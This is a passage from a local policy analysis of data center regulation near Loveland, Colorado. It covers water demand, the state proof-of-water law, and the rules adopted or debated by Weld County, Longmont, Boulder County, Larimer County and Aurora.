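Berthoud also uses C-BT and Windy Gap water, along with Big Thompson rights and shares in irrigation ditches, according to the Town of Berthoud's *CWP Grant Application*. It takes water from Carter Lake and Berthoud Reservoir and buys some from the Little Thompson Water District, according to the town's water quality report (Town of Berthoud, 2025). The district remained at the lowest level of its shortage plan in fall 2026, according to its *Quarterly News from LTWD* (2026). Berthoud's own drought status is unclear.

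An expansion doubled the capacity of Berthoud's treatment plant to 4 million gallons a day, according to the Town of Berthoud's *Water Treatment Plant*. The grant application, from about 2024, includes the question of how to reduce summer peaks, given limits on treatment capacity. The town's page on the expansion has no date, so it is unclear whether the larger plant has solved that problem. The town is also upgrading its pipeline from Carter Lake to rely less on Berthoud Reservoir.

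If Berthoud's residents use as much water as Loveland's, an average of 84 gallons a day each, they use about 980,000 gallons a day in total. A 100 MW data center would add 923,000 gallons a day at the highest rate, nearly doubling that demand. On a hot day, it could need about 30% of the plant's capacity. At the lower Colorado Springs rate, it would add 13% to residential use.

The mayor of Lochbuie, which adopted a five-year moratorium over concerns about water, wrote that one large data center can use as much water as the entire town (Jeffrey (2026), *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too*). That is plausible for a town of Berthoud's size if the data center is very large and relies on evaporative cooling. A 10 MW data center would use much less, adding between 1% and 9% to Berthoud's residential water use.

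Water consumption has an added drawback in Berthoud because the town is developing the rights and equipment to reuse its Windy Gap water. Any of that water that evaporates during cooling would not return through the sewer for reuse.

### Water used to make electricity

Generating a data center's electricity can use more water than cooling it does. Power generation for U.S. data centers consumed 211 billion gallons of water in 2023, according to an estimate cited by the Water Foundation. At that rate, about 1.2 gallons per kWh, generating power for a 10 MW data center would consume roughly 288,000 gallons a day, more than three times the data center's highest on-site use in the table.

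The national figure is a poor estimate for Loveland because the amount of water used to generate electricity depends heavily on the power source. Coal and gas plants usually need cooling water, and hydroelectric reservoirs lose water to evaporation. Wind and solar farms use almost none, so the water used to generate a data center's electricity should fall as Platte River replaces its coal plants.

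Dry cooling would save between 13,000 and 92,000 gallons of water a day in town, but if it needed 10% more electricity, power plants would use about 29,000 extra gallons a day at the national rate. The total savings could therefore be small or even negative. Loveland would still have good reason to favor dry cooling, because it would save water from the city's own supply.

### Setting a water limit

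Local rules matter because Colorado's Public Utilities Commission has no authority over data center water use, according to Rocky Mountain Voice. Senate Bill 102 would have set a standard of 0.4 liters of water per kWh, Bean notes. For a 10 MW data center, that is about 25,000 gallons a day.

An annual limit alone would let an operator use nearly all its allowance during the summer, so Loveland should also limit use on peak days and require monthly reports. FAS has proposed that sites of 10 MW or more file reports that include how much water they discharge. The city's meters would record withdrawals, but the city would also have to measure the water going to the sewer to estimate consumption.

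Colorado Springs Utilities studies any request for at least 250,000 gallons a day and may then require closed-loop cooling. A 25 MW data center would fall just below that threshold even at the highest rate of water use. The threshold is also too high for Loveland's smaller system, where the same share of average daily use in 2024 would be about 50,000 gallons.

In August, Aurora considered a stricter rule that would ban evaporative cooling, according to Harford (2026) in *Aurora lawmakers advance rules on data center water use*. A ban is easy to enforce, but it could exclude systems that save a lot of electricity by evaporating a little water on a few hot days. A daily limit would allow those systems and still exclude the heaviest water users.

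### Colorado's proof-of-water requirement

Under C.R.S. Section 29-20-303, part of a state law passed in 2008, a local government may not approve a permit for a larger development until the applicant shows that the water supply will be adequate for the completed project in quality, quantity, dependability and availability. The applicant can count reasonable conservation measures toward meeting that test in dry years.

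The developer normally submits a report by an engineer or water expert covering the project's water needs, its water source and how much that source yields under different conditions. If a utility will serve the project, the local government may accept a letter from the utility instead. In Loveland, the city's own utility would write that letter, and the city would decide whether it was good enough.

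The requirement covers site plans as well as rezonings and conditional uses, so it can apply even to a data center that the zoning code allows by right. It existed before any new application, so a developer can't use the filing-date rule to avoid it. But it might not apply to a project that converts an existing building without a site plan.

The law applies to projects that would use more water than 50 single-family homes, unless the local government chooses a lower threshold. At Loveland's household average, 50 homes use 9,500 gallons a day, though detached homes with lawns probably use more. A 2 MW data center would use less than that at the lower Colorado Springs rate and more at the higher one. A large dry-cooled center could be exempt because it needs so little water.

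The law doesn't let the city weigh a data center against other uses of its water. If there is enough water for the project, the applicant has met the requirement, even if the council would rather save that water for housing. The city also determines whether the supply is adequate only once during approval, unless the project's demand or supply changes materially. An operator who later added servers and cooling towers might not need a new determination, so Loveland should set a maximum daily water use in the permit or service agreement.

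### The December 8 session

Loveland's council will discuss the utility side of data centers at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, December 8, in the council chambers at 500 E. 3rd St. The city's utilities staff, Platte River chief executive Jason Frisbie, and Jason Mumm, a water and financial consultant, are due to speak, according to The NoCo Herald. Loveland TV will stream the meeting, and the city has posted the agenda and packet on its CivicWeb page.

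Mumm's role suggests that the council will hear about the price of water as well as the supply. Staff could help most by telling members how many gallons a day Loveland could promise a new customer in a second dry year without taking water from existing ones. They should give a separate figure for the hottest days, because an annual average would not show the months when a cooling tower uses the most water.

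## What five nearby governments decided

Loveland's councilors said in September that they wanted to learn from other municipalities, and by early December five nearby governments had made very different decisions. Weld County allows data centers of any size on industrial land, while Boulder County bans anything much bigger than a server room. Longmont and Larimer County chose limits in between. Aurora argued about a pause for more than three months and adopted one after Microsoft had already applied.

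### Weld County

Weld County's commissioners voted four to one in April to add data centers to the county's zoning code, after about three hours of public comment in which more than 25 residents spoke. After hearing them, the board asked for several changes dealing with power, water, noise and farmland. It is unclear what the residents said or why Commissioner James voted no.

Weld County has three industrial zones. In the lightest, I-1, a data center needs a "use by special review," which is similar to a conditional-use permit. In I-2 and I-3 it needs a site plan review, which county staff normally decide. A 100 MW data center in Weld's heavier industrial zones could therefore face less public review than a 12 MW one would under the Loveland staff proposal.

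Weld County prohibits data centers in its agricultural zone, which covers most of the unincorporated county. A developer who wanted to build there would have to ask the county commissioners to rezone the site, and they could refuse. The county doesn't limit the size of data centers, but the rezoning requirement gives the commissioners some control over large projects.

The definition covers data centers "with no limitation on peak electrical load." It has no minimum either, so the farm-zone ban might also stop an internet provider from putting a small equipment building in a rural area.

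The same definition comes closest to a size limit, because it counts backup power as part of a data center only if the backup systems generate less than 50 MW in total. Data centers usually install enough backup for their whole load, so the backup systems for a 100 MW project would probably exceed that limit and might need separate approval.

A developer also needs proof of water under state law and a "will serve" letter from an electric utility agreeing to supply the project. The letter helps confirm that the power exists, but it doesn't protect the utility's other customers from the cost. PVREA has to supply everyone in its territory anyway, so in its part of Weld the letter might settle little beyond timing and connection costs.

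The noise rule would be the most useful part for Loveland to copy. Most noise limits use the A-weighted decibel scale (dBA), which discounts low-pitched sound because people hear it less well. Weld applies its ordinary dBA limits at the property line and adds a limit of 65 decibels on the C-weighted scale (dBC), which counts low-pitched sound almost in full. A steady 125-hertz hum at 65 dBC would measure about 49 dBA, so it could meet an ordinary limit and still bother neighbors all night.

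### Longmont

Longmont's council voted in the second week of June to restrict data centers that would use more than 5% of the city's available power. No one had proposed a data center that large. Councilmember Matthew Popkin sponsored the ordinance, which was meant to limit data centers' effect on the community and its grid. It is unclear how the vote split or what opponents argued.

*Why Longmont leaders said no to massive data centers in town* (Turner and Paterson, 2026) puts the 5% limit at about 70 MW. That is 5% of 1,400 MW, about twice the record peak demand of all four Platte River communities combined, so it can't be 5% of Longmont's own demand. It might be 5% of the combined capacity of Platte River's power plants, since a utility with a lot of wind and solar needs far more capacity than its peak demand.

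The limit would be much lower if "available power" meant demand. Five percent of Platte River's record peak is about 35 MW. Longmont had about 99,000 people in the 2020 census, and if its use per person is similar to Loveland's, its own peak is around 200 MW, which would make the limit about 10 MW. A 25 MW colocation center would far exceed the limit based on Longmont's peak but would be allowed under the other two readings.

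The ordinance reportedly also has a fixed limit of 100 MW. If a project must satisfy both limits, the lower one applies, which is the 5% limit on all three readings. The 100 MW limit would have no effect until the city's available power passed 2,000 MW, after which it would keep the maximum from rising further. But if the ordinance bars only projects that exceed both limits, the 100 MW limit applies, and a 90 MW data center could go ahead. Requiring projects to satisfy both limits makes more sense for a rule meant to protect the grid, though a developer would have good reason to argue for the other interpretation.

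A percentage has an advantage over a fixed number because it adjusts as the utility grows or shrinks, but Loveland would need to define what the percentage is measured against. Five percent of Loveland's estimated 155 MW peak is less than 8 MW, which is below the threshold of the current suspension.

Longmont's cap also partly protects customers in Loveland, since the two cities share Platte River's costs. But the cap doesn't bind Platte River's other owners, and it seems to apply to each project separately. If each of the four owner communities accepted one 35 MW data center, the total would be 140 MW, about a fifth of Platte River's record peak.

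### Boulder County

Boulder County's commissioners adopted a six-month moratorium on June 2 and replaced it with permanent rules on November 10, about three weeks before it was due to expire. The vote was unanimous, VandenEinde reported. The rules ban data centers with more than 50 kilowatts of IT energy, according to *DC-26-0003*, the county's page on the code change. Smaller ones are allowed only in the light and general industrial districts, and each needs a special review.

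Like other local governments, the county had a code that didn't define data centers or assign them to zones. The commissioners also told staff from the start that they were interested in prohibiting data centers, which helps explain how the county finished within six months. A government that bans nearly every data center doesn't need to work out how much noise or water to allow a 25 MW one.

Staff had first proposed a limit of 75 kilowatts, which they described as "equivalent to the average daily energy use of 2.5 homes." That figure is too low by a factor of 24. A 75-kilowatt data center running all day uses 1,800 kilowatt-hours, enough for about 60 homes that each use 30. Staff seem to have compared one hour of the data center's use with a full day of a home's. It is unclear whether the mistake influenced the commissioners when they chose 50 kilowatts, but anyone who relied on the comparison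 would have thought the proposed limit much stricter than it was.

The limit is still very strict. A single cabinet of recent AI servers can draw more than 100 kilowatts, so the rule would exclude a data center with even one such cabinet. The limit counts "IT energy," presumably the power that goes to the computers, and leaves out cooling. If cooling and other equipment added 30%, a data center at the limit could draw 65 kilowatts in total.

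The main objection to so low a limit is that it excludes useful buildings along with the ones residents fear. Larimer County wants to keep allowing small data centers because they can support emergency dispatch, cellular networks, telehealth and the electrical grid. Many of these would need more than 50 kilowatts. Boulder County can more easily turn them away because its rules apply only to unincorporated land, and an internet provider could still look for a site in a city such as Boulder or Longmont. Loveland is a city where such a provider would look, so it has less reason to copy the limit.

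### Larimer County

Larimer County's pause began on January 27, before any of the others here. The commissioners held a public hearing on February 9 and extended the pause to August 25, then extended it again on July 13 to February 25, 2027, according to Larimer County's *Data Center Regulations*. It will have lasted almost 13 months by then, and courts may be more skeptical of pauses longer than a year. Nobody has had much reason to sue, because the county has received no data center applications.

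The draft rules would replace the pause with a cap of 30 MW at peak demand. The county took the number from Senate Bill 102, the failed state bill. It divides data centers into four classes:

| Class | Peak demand | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Micro or edge | Below 1 MW | Allowed, with restrictions |
| Small | 1 to 10 MW | Allowed, with restrictions |
| Large | Above 10 MW, up to 30 MW | Allowed, with restrictions |
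| Hyperscale | Above 30 MW | Banned |

The county's summary puts a project of exactly 10 MW in the small class, but the NoCo Herald had put it in the large one. The county should make the final text clear on this point.

The draft would allow data centers only in the light and heavy industrial zones. A developer with land elsewhere would need a rezoning, which the county expects to take one to several years. The draft requires noise studies by an engineer before and after construction, and it covers low-pitched sound and vibration as well as ordinary noise. The limits are stricter next to homes and sensitive habitat. Developers would also need plans for air quality and heat, and might have to pay for an outside expert to check their studies.

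At least 80% of a data center's power would have to be renewable. A 30 MW data center running at full power would need about 210,000 MWh of renewable energy a year, roughly the output of 56 MW of wind turbines at the rate Platte River expects from its next wind project. How hard the requirement is to meet depends on whether the county checks the 80% over a year or hour by hour. A developer could meet an annual requirement by contracting with a wind farm, but would need batteries or some other source for calm nights to meet an hourly one. Larimer County owns no power utility, so it would have to rely on the developer or the power supplier for the data.

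On water, the draft bans evaporative cooling and requires a closed-loop system or something equally efficient. It also sets a "water use efficiency" of 0.8, the ratio of water used to power consumed. A higher ratio means more water for the same power, but the county mistakenly describes it as more efficient.

The limit is also surprisingly loose. If it means 0.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, the usual unit, it is double the standard in Senate Bill 102 and about double the 2023 national average. A 10 MW data center could then use about 51,000 gallons a day and still comply. Nearly all the water savings would come from the ban on evaporative cooling, and the ratio would matter only if the county granted an exception.

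The county ran a survey until June 12. The county describes hyperscale data centers as a strong concern in the feedback, but it is unclear how many people responded or how their views divided. The feedback is therefore better evidence of what worried participants than of what most residents wanted. A second comment period, on the draft, closed on November 24.

The Planning Commission is due to hold a hearing on December 16 and the county commissioners on January 11. That leaves 45 days before the pause expires, enough for one round of changes but probably not for a major rewrite.

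### Aurora

On August 10, Aurora's council narrowly rejected a six-month moratorium proposed by Councilmember Amy Wiles. Members then voted 7–4 to write data center standards without a pause, according to Sentinel Colorado, the local newspaper. Wiles voted no. She wanted larger setbacks from neighborhoods and public reporting of energy and water use, and she expected the majority to favor large businesses, according to Kiowa County Press' *Aurora decides to regulate, but not ban, data centers*.

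The standards were to include a ban on evaporative cooling, but Aurora already controlled data centers' water use fairly well. The city's nine data centers used 0.3% of its supply, and its water manager said existing standards effectively ruled out heavy evaporative cooling, according to Axios' *Aurora mulls data center limits* (2026). Some residents objected to AI itself, and one told the council that AI couldn't expand without new data centers. A zoning code can do little about that objection but much more about noise. Denver7 reported that Councilmember Gianina Horton wanted the city to study noise even if it was costly.

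The council changed its mind because of a dispute over Trident, a project Vantage Data Centers had proposed near homes in northeast Aurora. Mayor Mike Coffman had cast the tie-breaking vote against the August moratorium, but by October 5 he wanted to stop Trident despite the "litigation risk that the city may face," according to Harford (2026) in *Aurora Mayor Coffman seeks to halt Trident data center project*.

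The size of that risk depended on how far along Trident was, which is unclear. If Vantage had only filed an application, it could have argued that Colorado's filing-date rule required the city to apply its old code. If Aurora had already approved a site-specific plan, Vantage would have had a vested right. The city could then generally have canceled the project only if the owner consented, the site had a serious hazard, or the city paid the costs the company had run up since the approval. Those costs include design, legal and site work, and could reach many millions of dollars for a large data center.

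Coffman also wanted an indefinite moratorium, which would have been harder to defend in court than one with an end date. He canceled a special meeting on it because he lacked the votes, according to Harford (2026) in *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium, citing votes*. The council rejected a moratorium on October 26 as residents shouted "shame," Harford reported. Another attempt failed in early November, at a meeting where a ban on tax incentives for data centers advanced. Councilmember Alison Coombs pointed out, however, that the council already votes on each of these incentives, according to Harford (2026) in *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push*.

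Meanwhile, Vantage had started looking for another site. It asked the city to hold off on both the moratorium and the new rules while it searched, according to Harford (2026) in *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium*. The filing-date rule could protect Trident's application at the old site, but a moratorium would block a new application for a better site elsewhere in Aurora. A moratorium could therefore have given Vantage a reason to stay next to the homes. The council may have been trying to address this problem when it took up a relocation rule for Trident along with the next moratorium proposal, which Sentinel Colorado (2026) reported in *Another proposed Aurora data center moratorium and Trident relocation rule face vote*. It is unclear what the rule provided or whether it passed.

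The council finally adopted a moratorium on November 23 that runs through September 2027. Harford quoted Coffman as saying, "I'm just grateful that the nightmare is over." Vantage abandoned its site because of concerns about nearby neighborhoods.

Aurora's moratorium came too late to stop Microsoft. The company applied in October to build a data center of about 385,000 square feet on land it owns near 56th Avenue and E-470, according to The Denver Focal's *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026). It revised the application on November 20, and the city's review cycle began on November 23, hours before the vote. All three dates fall before the moratorium, so which one counts as the filing date probably doesn't matter. As of December 1, Microsoft was going ahead with the project, according to *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new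 Aurora moratorium and regulations* (Harford, 2026).

The neighbors found the timing of Microsoft's October application suspicious. The council had been debating a pause since August, so Microsoft may have hurried to apply before one began. But Microsoft already owned the land and might have applied in October anyway.

The moratorium could still limit how much Microsoft builds. One resident asked whether the building was the first of five. In early December, The Denver Focal's *Aurora Council Weighs 750-Foot Buffer for Data Centers as Microsoft Project Looms* (2026) put the project at 1.5 million square feet, about four times the figure in the earlier report. If the application covers only the first building, Microsoft would have to wait until the moratorium ended to apply for the others, and those applications would have to meet whatever rules the council had adopted by then. If the application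 covers the whole site, the moratorium may not affect the project.

The council has not yet decided on one of those rules, which would ban data centers within 750 feet of residential zones and require case-by-case permits for those up to half a mile away. Microsoft could argue that a buffer adopted now doesn't apply to its October application. The city would have trouble invoking the health-and-safety exception for a rule it had debated for months.

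For Loveland, Aurora's experience with Microsoft is the best evidence that it was right to act before anyone applied.

### The same two projects under five sets of rules

The table assumes that a developer proposes a new data center on industrial land and does not use evaporative cooling.

| Government | 10 MW project | 100 MW project |
|---|---|---|
| Weld County | Can apply | Can apply, though backup generators may need separate approval |
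| Longmont | Probably allowed, but at the limit if 5% refers to the city's own demand | Barred on the likeliest reading |
| Boulder County | Banned | Banned |
| Larimer County, current pause | Can't apply until the pause ends on February 25, 2027 | Can't apply until the pause ends on February 25, 2027 |
| Larimer County, draft rules | Can apply, with 80% renewable power | Banned |
| Aurora | Can't apply until the moratorium ends in September 2027 | Can't apply until the moratorium ends in September 2027 |

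Some of the differences come from how each government measures a data center. Boulder County counts IT energy, and Larimer County counts the whole facility's peak demand. Loveland could avoid some confusion by using Larimer's measure, since the county's rules apply to the land around much of the city.

### Whether projects cross the boundary

If Larimer County adopts its draft, developers will have no legal site for a 100 MW project in unincorporated Larimer or Boulder County, but they could still apply in neighboring Weld County. Large projects will probably move there.

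There is little evidence so far that this has happened. Larimer County, Loveland and Longmont had no large projects to turn away, though some developers may have stayed away without applying. The best test would be whether applications in Weld rose after its neighbors imposed limits. It is unclear whether Weld has received any since April.

Vantage's decision to leave its Aurora site shows that a developer can give up a location even after a long fight over it. But Vantage started looking elsewhere a month before the moratorium passed, so neighborhood opposition, rather than the moratorium, seems to have been the main cause. Where the project will go is also unclear. If it ends up elsewhere in Aurora, the opposition will have moved it away from homes but not into another government's jurisdiction.

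Logan County, in the state's northeastern corner, adopted a moratorium in October 2025 and replaced it with permanent rules in February, shortly after Larimer County began its pause. *Colorado Moratoria* connects Logan's moratorium with officials' discussion of a possible data center request of nearly 2,000 MW, so the interest probably came before Larimer's pause rather than being displaced by it. A project that size would need almost three times Platte River's record peak and was never likely to fit in Loveland.

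Smaller projects are less likely to move far. A 10 MW colocation center often depends on local businesses that want their servers nearby, so if Loveland refused one, its developer might well try Fort Collins or Weld County. A company training AI models can choose from a much larger area. Spark's other two listed sites were in Kansas and Michigan, so a strict rule in Loveland could send Spark's investment out of state just as easily as to a neighboring county.

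Power supply also makes moving harder. A developer who left Loveland for unincorporated Weld County would need a different utility and have to start its grid studies over. The move would shift most of the financial risk from Loveland's electric customers to PVREA's members or Xcel's customers, some of whom live in Berthoud.

Loveland residents could still hear a data center just outside the city and breathe the exhaust from its generators, while most of the property tax went elsewhere. A data center in Weld County that needed a lot of Colorado-Big Thompson water could also raise the price Loveland pays for new supplies, because cities, farms and businesses across the region buy and sell rights to that water.

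Annexation can also change which government's rules apply to a project. If Larimer County bans data centers above 30 MW and Loveland sets a higher limit, the owner of land just outside the city would have a reason to ask Loveland to annex it. The council could refuse, but it would be making that decision with a developer already waiting. A 30 MW limit in Loveland would remove this reason to seek annexation and still allow the 25 MW colocation centers that one councilor asked about. The council could also keep a higher limit and refuse to annex land for data centers, but a later council could change that policy.

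Tara Miller, one of the Aurora residents who fought Trident, told The Denver Focal that "this patchwork approach" wasn't working and that the state should step in. Minimum state standards would help most where local rules are weakest, for example by requiring data centers in Weld to pay the full cost of their power. Neighboring governments' rules would still differ unless the state also stopped them from setting stricter ones, and Boulder County would lose the most from that restriction.
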